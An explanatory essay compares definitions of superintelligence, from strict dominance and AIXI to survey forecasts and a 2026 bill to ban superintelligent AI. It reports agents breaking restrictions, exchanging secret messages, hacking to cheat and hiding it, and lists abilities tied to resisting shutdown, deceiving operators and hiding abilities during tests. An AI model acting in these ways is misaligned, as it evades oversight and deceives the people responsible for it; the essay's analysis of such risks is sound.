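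### Tic-tac-toe and strict dominance

In domain *i*, an AI scores *a*<sub>i</sub>, the best human scores *h*<sub>i</sub>, and the ceiling is *c*<sub>i</sub>. The AI strictly dominates humans if *a*<sub>i</sub> > *h*<sub>i</sub> in every domain.

A machine cannot surpass humans in every domain if one domain, such as tic-tac-toe, leaves no room to improve on the best human performance. If tic-tac-toe counts as an intellectual activity, no machine could be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, however well it did everything else.

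Good probably did not have tic-tac-toe in mind, and a sympathetic reader could take "all the intellectual activities" to mean a person's thinking as a whole. But a one-line summary on Arbital still makes the strict claim, describing a superintelligence as "strictly higher-performing than any and all humans" on every cognitive problem. No machine can meet that standard, because people can already play tic-tac-toe optimally.

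The words "or optimal" in Yudkowsky's full definition solve this problem. If *m*<sub>i</sub> is the smallest lead that counts as significant in domain *i*, his condition is

*a*<sub>i</sub> ≥ min(*h*<sub>i</sub> + *m*<sub>i</sub>, *c*<sub>i</sub>) for every *i*

The AI has to lead by *m*<sub>i</sub> where there is enough headroom, and reach the ceiling where there isn't. The second requirement can be harsh. Suppose the best human answers 490 of 500 questions correctly, and a significant lead is 20 questions. An AI that answers 499 correctly is not strongly superhuman, because it leads by only nine, and it is not optimal, because it misses one. Under a literal reading of the definition, that one wrong answer would keep it from counting as a superintelligence.

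Weak dominance requires only that the AI never score below the best human in any domain and score higher in at least one. An AI that beats the best human in 499 of 500 domains and ties in the other, such as tic-tac-toe, qualifies. But even weak dominance is impossible if "every domain" includes every task that someone could invent.

### A task built to defeat one AI

A tester can make an exact copy of any AI whose answers are fully determined by its program and input, then ask the original this question: "Name a whole number from one to a million. You score a point unless you give the number that your copy gave when it was asked this question."

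The copy receives exactly the same words, so it gives the same number, and the AI scores 0. A person who picks a number at random will score a point 999,999 times in a million. The AI is therefore worse than people at this task. It doesn't qualify under the words "or optimal" either, because the maximum score is 1.

An AI that learns from its mistakes has the same problem. Suppose it has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and the tester runs a copy of it to find out each prediction in advance, then makes the digit the opposite. The AI will get every digit wrong, however it changes its method, while someone guessing by tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

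The argument assumes that the tester can predict what the AI will do. An AI that picks its number at random, in a way the tester can't reproduce, does as well as the person. The argument also produces a different task for each AI, rather than one task that every AI fails. A second AI could easily pass the first one's test.

The task also doesn't measure much ability. People do well at it only because they are not that particular AI. If someone could predict a chess champion's answers perfectly, the same trick would defeat the champion. The argument therefore rules out an AI that is "never worse at any task whatsoever", but it gives no reason to expect people to remain better than AI at anything they care about.

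### The no-free-lunch theorems

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) objects to truly general definitions on different grounds. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorems (David Wolpert and William Macready, 1997), which show, roughly, that all search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems.

A simple example shows why. Each of two boxes either contains a prize or is empty, and each player may open only one. One player always opens the left box, and another always opens the right.

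| Left box | Right box | Left player's score | Right player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Prize | Empty | 1 | 0 |
| Empty | Prize | 0 | 1 |
| Prize | Prize | 1 | 1 |

Each player averages 0.5 over the four possible problems. The players' averages are also equal for any finite number of boxes and any range of prizes, even if they use what they have found to decide where to look next, as long as they never open the same box twice.

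The theorem rules out weak dominance over this set of problems. If an AI and a person have the same average score and the AI never does worse, it can never do better either, because a single win without any losses would raise its average above the person's.

All of this depends on giving every possible problem equal weight, and almost all of those problems have no pattern. Imagine 1,000 boxes, each of which either holds a prize or is empty. Listing the contents takes 1,000 binary digits, and fewer than one in 500 such lists can be shortened by ten or more digits. In a problem without a pattern, you can't use the boxes you have opened to predict the rest, so intelligence is useless. Diseases, markets and proofs have patterns. The theorem is about averages over all problems, and it leaves open whether an AI could beat people at every problem with the kinds of pattern found in medicine or physics.

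Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. If an AI divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This argument is strongest for tasks that have little in common, and it would be decisive if every task had to be learned separately. But someone who has learned arithmetic can use it in cooking, accounting and navigation without relearning it.

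Goldfeder and colleagues add that humans are not general either. In their view, even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can easily beat him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough. If they are right, an AI could beat people at everything people do and still be far from general.

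### Ismail's no-go theorem

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, proves that a superhuman AI can't exist under certain conditions. Under his definition, which is close to weak dominance, the AI must outperform a representative human in at least one game and never be outperformed. Experts must also never judge its strategy to be below average. One player outperforms another if it earns a higher expected payoff when the two play the game in both roles.

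The games have two players who take turns and can see everything, as in chess. Unlike in chess, both players can gain at once. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Access:** the human can read the AI's code at any point, and so knows its strategy.
- **Rationality:** the human chooses whatever earns the most against that strategy.
- **Freedom of the mind:** the AI can't copy the human's brain or predict what the human will choose.

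The proof uses the centipede game, in which players take turns to stop the game or let it continue. The total payoff grows each turn, but whoever stops gets the larger share. These are possible payoffs for a game of ten turns:

| When the game stops | Player who stops | Other player |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Turn 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Turn 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Turn 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Turn 10 | 11 | 9 |

If nobody stops, the first player gets 12 and the second gets 10. By backward induction, however, the game ends on turn 1 with payoffs of 2 and 0. The second player prefers 11 to 10 and would stop on turn 10. The first player foresees this and would stop on turn 9, and so on back to turn 1. In experiments with long games of this kind, most people let the game continue at first and earn much more as a result.

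The AI therefore faces a dilemma. If it stops immediately, it earns less than ordinary people do, and experts will judge its strategy below average. If it lets the game continue, a human who has read its code can stop one turn before it does. Suppose the AI moves first and plans to stop on turn 7. The human stops on turn 6 and wins 7 to 5. If they swap roles and the AI plans to stop on turn 8, the human stops on turn 7 and wins 8 to 6.

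Random choices complicate the proof. A rational human maximizes their own payoff, even if that means earning less than the AI. With the payoffs above, suppose the AI moves second, stops on turn 2 70% of the time and otherwise never stops. The human does best by never stopping, which earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 12 = 4.3 on average, while the AI earns 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1. When the AI moves first, it can stop immediately 55% of the time and otherwise never stop, which earns it 5.15 on average to the human's 4.95. The AI therefore finishes ahead in both roles, even though the human has read its code.

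Ismail's proof excludes only AIs that stop immediately more than 75% of the time, which this AI does not do. Experts might still judge its strategy below average, because people who cooperate for longer usually earn more. But the result then depends on the exact payoffs and how strict the experts are.

Ismail explains what happens without each assumption. If the human can't read the code, they have to guess the AI's strategy and may guess wrong. An irrational human may choose badly even with full knowledge. If the AI can simulate the human's brain, the AI may be the one that stops a turn earlier.

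Access is the hardest assumption to meet in practice. A modern AI model contains billions of numbers that nobody can read as a strategy, so the human would need to run a copy and test it. Access matters much less in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, reading the code of a perfect tic-tac-toe program won't help anyone beat it.

An AI that is outperformed may still have done well by its own standards. In the example where it loses by 7 to 5, it earns more than the 2 it would have got by stopping immediately. Ismail makes no claim about whether anyone could build a superhuman AI. He recommends wide access to AI research and strict rules on digital copies of human brains, but the theorem supports these policies only as ways to keep an AI beatable in some games, and doesn't show that they would make it safe.

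### Exceptions and important domains

Bostrom's "virtually all" allows an AI to count as superintelligent even if it fails at a few contrived tasks. But the proportion of domains in which an AI succeeds depends on how the domains are divided. Suppose an AI succeeds in 99 domains out of 100. If someone divides the remaining one into 50 smaller domains, the AI succeeds in 99 out of 149, or about 66%, even though its abilities haven't changed.

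An AI's few weaknesses may also matter more than all its strengths. For example, an AI that was far better than people at everything except remembering the previous day could not run a company.

Combining "virtually all" with "greatly exceeds" creates another problem. People can read a clock, spell common words and add small numbers almost perfectly. If a fifth of the domains of interest are like this, no system can greatly exceed human performance in virtually all of them. Yudkowsky's "or optimal" handles such domains better, although in most other domains nobody can check whether a system is optimal.

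The phrases "of interest" and "practically important" exclude tasks like naming any number except the copy's, but someone still has to decide what counts. Tic-tac-toe interests children, and number theory had few practical uses before modern cryptography. Yudkowsky and Soares's version seems the easiest to use, because people can argue about whether a particular domain matters without first listing every domain.

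Goldfeder and colleagues would replace generality with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and to do useful things that people can't. They base the definition on learning rather than performance because learning suggests an obvious measure, the time an AI needs to master a new task. They argue that a definition based on performance requires an endlessly growing set of tests. But someone still has to choose which tasks to use when measuring how fast a system learns.

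*From AGI to ASI* also considers a definition it calls "human obsolescence", under which a system is a superintelligence if it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This extends the idea of efficiency from a single domain to general intelligence. The definition still works when perfect play only leads to a tie, as in tic-tac-toe, because human advice can't improve perfect play. The report prefers its other definition because human obsolescence is a higher standard and because the name is misleading, since someone would still have to decide which work was worth doing even if people had nothing left to add.

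### The Legg–Hutter score and AIXI

A definition can also drop the requirement to win everywhere and use an average. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by average performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. The score of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum covers every computable environment *μ*, which includes a world and a rule for giving rewards. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to be at most 1. *K* is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra digit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 digits counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

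With just three tasks, the calculation might look like this:

| Task | Program length | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 digit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 digits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 digits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Agent A's total is about 0.69 and agent B's is about 0.58, so A counts as more intelligent, even though it does very badly at the third task and B does that task perfectly.

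A task built to defeat one AI also has little effect on that AI's average score. The task's environment has to contain a copy of the AI, so if the shortest description of the AI is a billion digits long, the task will usually need a program of about that length. Its weight in the average will then be around 2^(−1,000,000,000).

AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible score. It works as follows:

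1. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and treats simpler ones as more probable.
2. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.
3. It chooses the action that leads to the highest expected reward over the long run, averaged over all the hypotheses.

AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. It tries an unfamiliar action when what it might learn is likely to pay off later.

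*From AGI to ASI* states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this weighting, but that other agents can do better in particular environments. For example, a specialized system may beat AIXI on a given set of benchmarks. As the set of tasks grows broader, AIXI eventually overtakes the specialist, provided that both have learned from the same data. So the highest possible intelligence on this measure does not imply weak dominance.

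No computer can run AIXI, because neither its choices nor the score is computable. Programs can approximate it, but simple versions need enormous increases in computing power for small gains. The original theory covers only computable worlds, so it can't describe a world that contains AIXI, a limitation that a 2025 extension addresses.

The weights create a more practical problem, because program length depends on the programming language. If task 3 took one digit and task 1 took three in another language, agent A's total would fall to about 0.39 and agent B's would rise to about 0.73, making B the more intelligent agent. Any general-purpose language can simulate any other with a program of fixed length, so the difference in program length between two languages is bounded. But a bound of 100 digits still allows a weight to change by a factor of 2^100.

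Goldfeder and colleagues call the Legg–Hutter definition infeasible, because no system with finite resources can be strong at so many tasks. That is a good objection to making the maximum score a goal, but a system could score far higher than any person without coming near the maximum. Google DeepMind's report uses the score as a continuous scale on which superintelligence lies well above human level, though it doesn't calculate a score for either.

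An ordinary average can hide serious weaknesses that a geometric mean can expose. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) rates AI agents from 0 to 1 on ten qualities, such as planning, memory and autonomy, and multiplies the ratings together in a weighted geometric mean. With two equally weighted qualities, ratings of 1 and 0.25 give √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5, compared with an ordinary average of 0.625. Ratings of 1 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 0.5.

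A single zero therefore makes the overall score 0, whatever the system's strengths. Chojecki has to give physical action no weight when rating software without a body, or all such software would score 0. The choice of qualities matters even more here than in an ordinary average.

### Uneven systems in 2026

Current AI systems show why the choice of definition matters. *From AGI to ASI* lists refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by systems from OpenAI and Anthropic among AI's recent feats. The hypothesis says that no method can solve the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Computer scientists have relied on it for more than two decades to argue that many other problems are hard.

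On this one problem, AI may have met something like Google DeepMind's standard, since a whole research field had failed to find the answer in more than ten years. The comparison slightly overstates the AI's achievement, though, because most researchers believed the hypothesis, so few were trying to refute it, and they were never a coordinated team.

Google DeepMind also reports that AI has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and has found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. But the same report lists continual learning, handling very long texts and robust planning as clear weaknesses of today's models.

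These feats come from several systems, so they don't prove that any single model is this uneven. Some of the gap could also be due to how quickly results can be checked. A computer can quickly check a proof or test a translated program, while a long plan may take months to succeed or fail.

A model is not weakly dominant if the best people still plan better than it does, even if it has made a mathematical breakthrough. Under Bostrom's definition, someone would have to decide whether such weaknesses are rare exceptions, and it would be hard to argue that planning is one, because it is part of most jobs. If abilities are averaged, the result depends on how much weight a mathematical breakthrough gets compared with a reliable plan. *From AGI to ASI* also allows that progress may be uneven, and notes that the first system to reach human level on most tasks will already be superhuman at many of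 them.

### Sufficient but rarely necessary

A system may not need to surpass humans in every domain to be useful or dangerous. In the discussion on Arbital, Christiano called this notion of superintelligence a sufficient condition for many interesting things but "not a necessary condition for almost anything". He argued that neither the safety problem nor an AI's economic value changes in kind when the AI becomes "smarter in every way", and that the main change is in how hard it is for people to contribute anything useful.

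If an AI is better than people at everything, it is better than people at finding security holes in software. But an AI could be excellent at finding security holes while writing dull novels and misjudging which findings matter in a report. Anyone who waited for superintelligence before protecting their computers would therefore wait too long.

Yudkowsky partly agreed, accepting in the same exchange that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. His page on superintelligence similarly states that supposing superintelligence "is usually sufficient but will rarely be necessary". He defended the concept of efficiency for other reasons. Enough cognitive ability would plausibly make a system efficient, and the concept separates such systems from weaker things like corporations. It also gives a quick answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will follow a plan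 when a person can already see a better one.

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that superintelligence is "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction, and the AIs in their takeover scenario start out only slightly smarter than people. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* argues that an AI could reshape the future without surpassing humans at every intellectual activity. Even an infrahuman AI might matter if it could improve itself beyond that level.

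Yudkowsky's proposal is to name the ability that causes each problem instead of writing that the problem appears "on approaching superintelligence". Arbital lists many candidates, including these:

| Concern | Ability that might be enough |
|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | Knowing that it runs on hardware with an off switch, and planning toward goals across domains |
| Deceiving its operators | Predicting what they expect to see and how they will react |
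| Improving itself | Skill at programming or computer science |
| Gaining a decisive material advantage | Enough skill in biology or engineering to build factories that copy themselves quickly |
| Outpacing human countermeasures | Gaining abilities faster than people can respond |

None of these abilities requires an AI to beat the best human at everything, and some need not be superhuman. For example, many people know where the off switch is. These abilities are also easier to test for than superiority in every domain, although an AI that could predict what its operators expected might hide its abilities during a test.

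Someone has to think of each dangerous ability on the list in advance, so a capable AI might cause harm through one that nobody has listed. Assuming that an AI is better than people at everything avoids this problem, which is a good reason to keep the assumption when working out the worst case.

Christiano pointed out that assuming an AI is smarter than humans in every way can make the safety problem easier. An AI that understood people at least as well as an average college graduate would rarely misread an ordinary instruction, but one that was superhuman at engineering and poor at understanding people could misread an instruction and then carry out the wrong task extremely well.

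## How definitions change forecasts and laws

Forecasters and legislators need a definition of advanced AI that someone can apply to a real system on a particular date. Small differences in wording, such as "virtually all" instead of "every" or "exceed" instead of "match", can move a forecast by decades or decide whether a company is breaking the law.

### Two questions to AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2,778 replies. AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. It chose at random who got which question.

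AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average reached 50%, along with the results of two earlier rounds.

| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap in the 2023 results is hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than humans can also do every occupation better. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

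The earlier questions may explain some of the gap. People who got the occupation version first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. They probably had difficult cases in mind when they reached the main question. People who got the task version had no such list. Anyone who quotes only one of the two dates as the experts' view omits another date from the same survey that differs by decades.

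In both versions, researchers were told to ignore aspects of work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. Without this exclusion, the answer to either question might be "never". Even a machine that weighed evidence better than any juror could not serve, because the law requires a person.

The exclusion is harder to apply to nursing. Some patients find comfort in knowing that another person cares about them. One researcher might ignore that part of the job, while another might count comforting patients as a skill that a machine has to match. They could give different dates even if they agreed about future technology.

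The exclusion also doesn't cover tasks that people can already do perfectly. A machine can play tic-tac-toe more cheaply than a trained person but not better, so on a literal reading machines will never do every task better. The researchers evidently didn't read the question that way, since most gave dates.

The 2023 answers are now mainly of historical interest because AI has improved so much since then. Respondents gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task by 2027, and recent forecasts for a similar milestone are far higher.

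### The AI Futures Project's milestones

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Lifland and colleagues, who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

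Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

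The group's milestones use different kinds of comparison. The table's definition of superintelligence comes from the AI Futures Model, the forecasting model used for these updates.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
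| Top-expert-dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Superintelligence | Ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first two definitions avoid the problem of combining scores from many tasks, because they depend on what a company would choose. An AI researcher could be poor at some parts of the job and still qualify if its strengths elsewhere made up for this. It would not have to be efficient, either. The comparison is between AI alone and people alone, so a team of both might do better than either.

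No company has to choose between having only AI engineers and only human ones, so forecasters will have to judge when a company would prefer the AI if it had to choose. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Lifland and colleagues describe top-expert-dominating AI in a second way, as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The two descriptions could come apart. An AI that did every office job as well as an ordinary employee could automate all white-collar work without being better than top experts at anything. Another AI might beat top experts at 98% of tasks but be unable to supervise a project that lasts a year, which some office jobs require. The 35–65% can't apply equally to both descriptions unless the two milestones arrive at nearly the same time. (They might, if AI is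 improving quickly enough.)

White-collar work also leaves out most physical labor, which the 2023 survey included. A machine that could do "every task" would have to fix pipes and lay bricks, so some of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the definitions.

The forecasting method seems to matter much less than the definition. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. A version of their model that matches METR's estimate has a median of February 2027. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These forecasts span about a year and a half, compared with the 69-year gap between the forecasts for the two questions in the 2023 survey.

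### A margin measured in human ability

The definition of superintelligence in the table supplies what many others lack, a number for "far better". If the median professional scores *m* and the best human scores *h*, the AI has to score at least

*h* + 2(*h* − *m*)

Chess shows how high this standard is. Suppose a median professional has an Elo rating of 2200 and the best human has 2837. The gap is 637 points, so an AI would need a rating of 2837 + 2 × 637, or 4111. Today's best programs, at about 3700, easily beat every human but fall about 400 points short of the standard.

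In many domains, no AI could meet the definition. If the median professional scores 60 on a 100-point test and the best human scores 90, the AI would need 150 points. As with Bostrom's definition, such domains are too common to count as the exceptions that "virtually all" allows. Adding Yudkowsky's "or optimal" would solve the problem. Without it, forecasters have to assume that the definition refers to some underlying ability that can keep increasing after scores reach their maximum.

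### A Metaculus question with fixed pass marks

The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question about when developers will announce the first general AI system. A forecasting site has to decide at some point whether an event has happened, so the question replaces broad comparisons with four tests for a single system:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person.
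- It controls a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions.
- It scores at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, the test of general knowledge mentioned earlier, and averages at least 90%.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first attempt.

The rule for MMLU allows weaknesses but limits how bad they can be. Suppose the test had only ten subjects. A system that scored 95% in nine and 50% in the tenth would fail despite averaging 90.5%, but it would pass if it scored 76% in the tenth.

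Tasks without headroom are not a problem, because the system only has to reach a set threshold, not outperform a person. For example, it passes the Turing test by seeming as human as the human participants do. However, a system could meet all four conditions and still be worse than experts at most things.

But fixed marks depend on the quality of the tests. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Some of these errors, such as unclear wording, might not change which answer is marked correct. But if the answer key were wrong on more than a quarter of the questions, a system that answered every question correctly would score below 75% in virology and fail the whole test.

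### From the 2025 statement to the 2026 bill

Legal definitions need even more care, because people can go to prison if a definition covers what they did. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook for people who draft AI laws, warns that changing a few words can substantially alter what a law covers.

The word "superintelligence" does not by itself specify a level of ability. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would use it for AI in general because "artificial" makes AI sound fake (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

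The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, sets a very high threshold for superintelligence. Its signers, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to the definitions by Bostrom and Yudkowsky in the previous section. This description appears in a sentence about what companies are trying to build, and the call for a ban doesn't define the term again.

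That is precise enough for a petition, whose signers only have to agree on a general aim, but a bill to ban superintelligence has to define superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the call for a ban in a draft bill of March 2026, but that bill would have stopped the construction of AI data centers, so the term it had to define was "data center" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

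Descriptions of what the bill would ban do not agree:

| Date | Source | AI's performance | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Sponsors' press release | Surpasses human intelligence | Not specified |
| September 3 | Sponsors' summary | Matches or exceeds humans, or could after easy changes | A broad range |
| September 23 | Associated Press | Exceeds human cognitive ability | Not specified |
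| September 23 | Roll Call | Exceeds human cognition | "Across domains" |
| September 25 | The Next Web | Beats human cognitive performance | Most |

The press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), links to the summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), so the sponsors gave two different thresholds on the same day. Fortune published the Associated Press story as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The last row comes from Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), which describes the text the sponsors introduced.

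All three news reports on the introduced bill describe AI that is better than people, so the bill most likely requires a system to exceed human performance. The sponsors used "match or exceed" in a summary they released almost three weeks earlier, and they probably changed the wording before introducing the bill. Because the reporters paraphrased the definition, their accounts don't show whether the bill still covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach the threshold.

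### What "match" and "most" change

Suppose legislators agree on a list of 100 tasks, and a system beats people at 40, ties with them at 30 and loses at 30. A law against systems that match or exceed people at most tasks would ban this system, because it does so at 70. The system would be legal if the law banned only those that exceed people at most tasks, since it exceeds them at 40. Under the 2025 statement's wording, it isn't close to being a superintelligence.

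Suppose a law covers only AI systems that exceed people at most of 100 tasks. If people already did 60 of those tasks perfectly, the law would cover no system, because a system could at best tie with people on those 60. Changing the wording to "match or exceed" would close that loophole, but the law would then also cover systems that are no better than people at any task. A legislator could avoid both problems by keeping "exceed" and counting only the tasks that people don't already do perfectly.

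"A broad range" is looser than "most". Twenty very different tasks out of 100 might count as a broad range. For comparison, the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* describes the AI targeted by proposed bans as surpassing people in "nearly all domains".

None of these descriptions specifies which humans the system is compared with. For the reasons given earlier, whether they are typical adults or leading experts could matter more than whether the system must match or exceed them.

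Another Senate bill, in the text on congress.wiki, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that could "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The summary from the other bill's sponsors uses almost the same words to define superintelligence, although most writers use that term for something well beyond AGI.

The Sanders and Casar bill has a second definition of superintelligence, which does not compare AI with people. It covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet this definition through skill at designing viruses, for example, even if it were worse than people at nearly everything else. This approach is similar to Yudkowsky's advice to name the ability that causes the problem.

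### Does the bill cover AI that already exists?

Another part of the bill sets a much lower threshold. Del Schlangen, writing in the magazine Reason in November 2026, points out that the bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system with any one of them would be banned. Nobody could develop, own, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside their own company.

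The first trait on the list is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call.

Schlangen argues that banning AI with these traits would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing now. In a September press release, the sponsors said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done.

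The charge is largely right, though it depends partly on what "automate" means. If it means doing the whole research process without people, no current system qualifies, because that would take roughly the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. If automating part of the process is enough, current systems easily qualify, and so might some ordinary software that adjusts a model's settings automatically. "Greatly accelerate" is no clearer. METR's estimate implies that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, and a court could reasonably rule either way on whether that counts as "greatly".

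Deception is an even easier test. Any chatbot that can play a character who lies can arguably deceive people, and models could do that years ago. Unless the bill or the new department narrows the term, the list covers systems that nobody would call superintelligent.

The wording of the main definition may therefore have little practical effect. A system close to exceeding people at most tasks would almost certainly already have at least one of the six traits, so the bill would ban it whether the definition required it to match people or exceed them.

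The temporary pause uses another threshold. Stan reports that it would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. A company can calculate that number before training starts, without testing the system or choosing people to compare it with. But the amount of computing used to train a system is only a rough guide to what it can do. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would cover a model that old but would not cover a more efficient one trained with slightly less than 10^25.

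### The sponsors' case for acting early

Sanders and Casar argue that companies are already losing control of their systems. According to the sponsors' press release, they learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. The sponsors also warn that people have used AI to create new viruses, which suggests that it could help make biological weapons.

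These incidents support a ban on particular abilities better than a ban on systems that match people at many tasks. None of the agents needed to be better than the best human hacker, and an AI as good as people at a broad range of office work might never try to escape. But the incidents also support setting the threshold below superintelligence. If a company can miss a breach for two weeks with today's systems, waiting until a system is better than people at most things leaves little time to correct a mistake.

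Meta and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that they would stop development if they could not make their systems safe, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. In the press release, the sponsors accuse all three of taking no meaningful steps to back up these commitments. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

Casar added that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped the technology would lead to medical breakthroughs. But the bill's list of traits could also ban models that are useful for medicine, because a model good enough at biology to help discover drugs may also be good enough to help design a weapon.

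Some people who share the sponsors' concerns want a narrower law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press.

### Five verdicts on one system

The best model that Anthropic's researchers were using in November 2026 can write software, answer exam questions and summarize documents better than most adults. It also speeds up AI research. But it probably shares the weaknesses that Google DeepMind's researchers listed for current models, such as unreliable long-term planning and difficulty learning continually.

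| Wording | Is the model covered? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement: significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No | None, because some people still plan better |
| Sponsors' summary: matches or exceeds humans at a broad range of tasks | Almost certainly | How many tasks make a broad range |
| Introduced bill: beats humans at most tasks | Probably, against typical adults; no, against the best experts | Which humans |
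| Precursor trait: automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Probably | Whether automating part of the work is enough |
| AI Futures Project: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No | How soon a later model will be |

A company that relied on the 2025 statement could keep developing this model for some time, but it would already have to stop under the wording of the sponsors' summary. The introduced bill might allow the model under its main definition but ban it for having a precursor trait.

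In an interview released on November 11, Casar called for a shorter "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought it might win some Republican support. Such a law would not have to rank a system against people. It would still have to specify how much of the work AI must do to count as recursive self-improvement, because engineers already use AI to help build its successors. Schlangen notes that the September bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.
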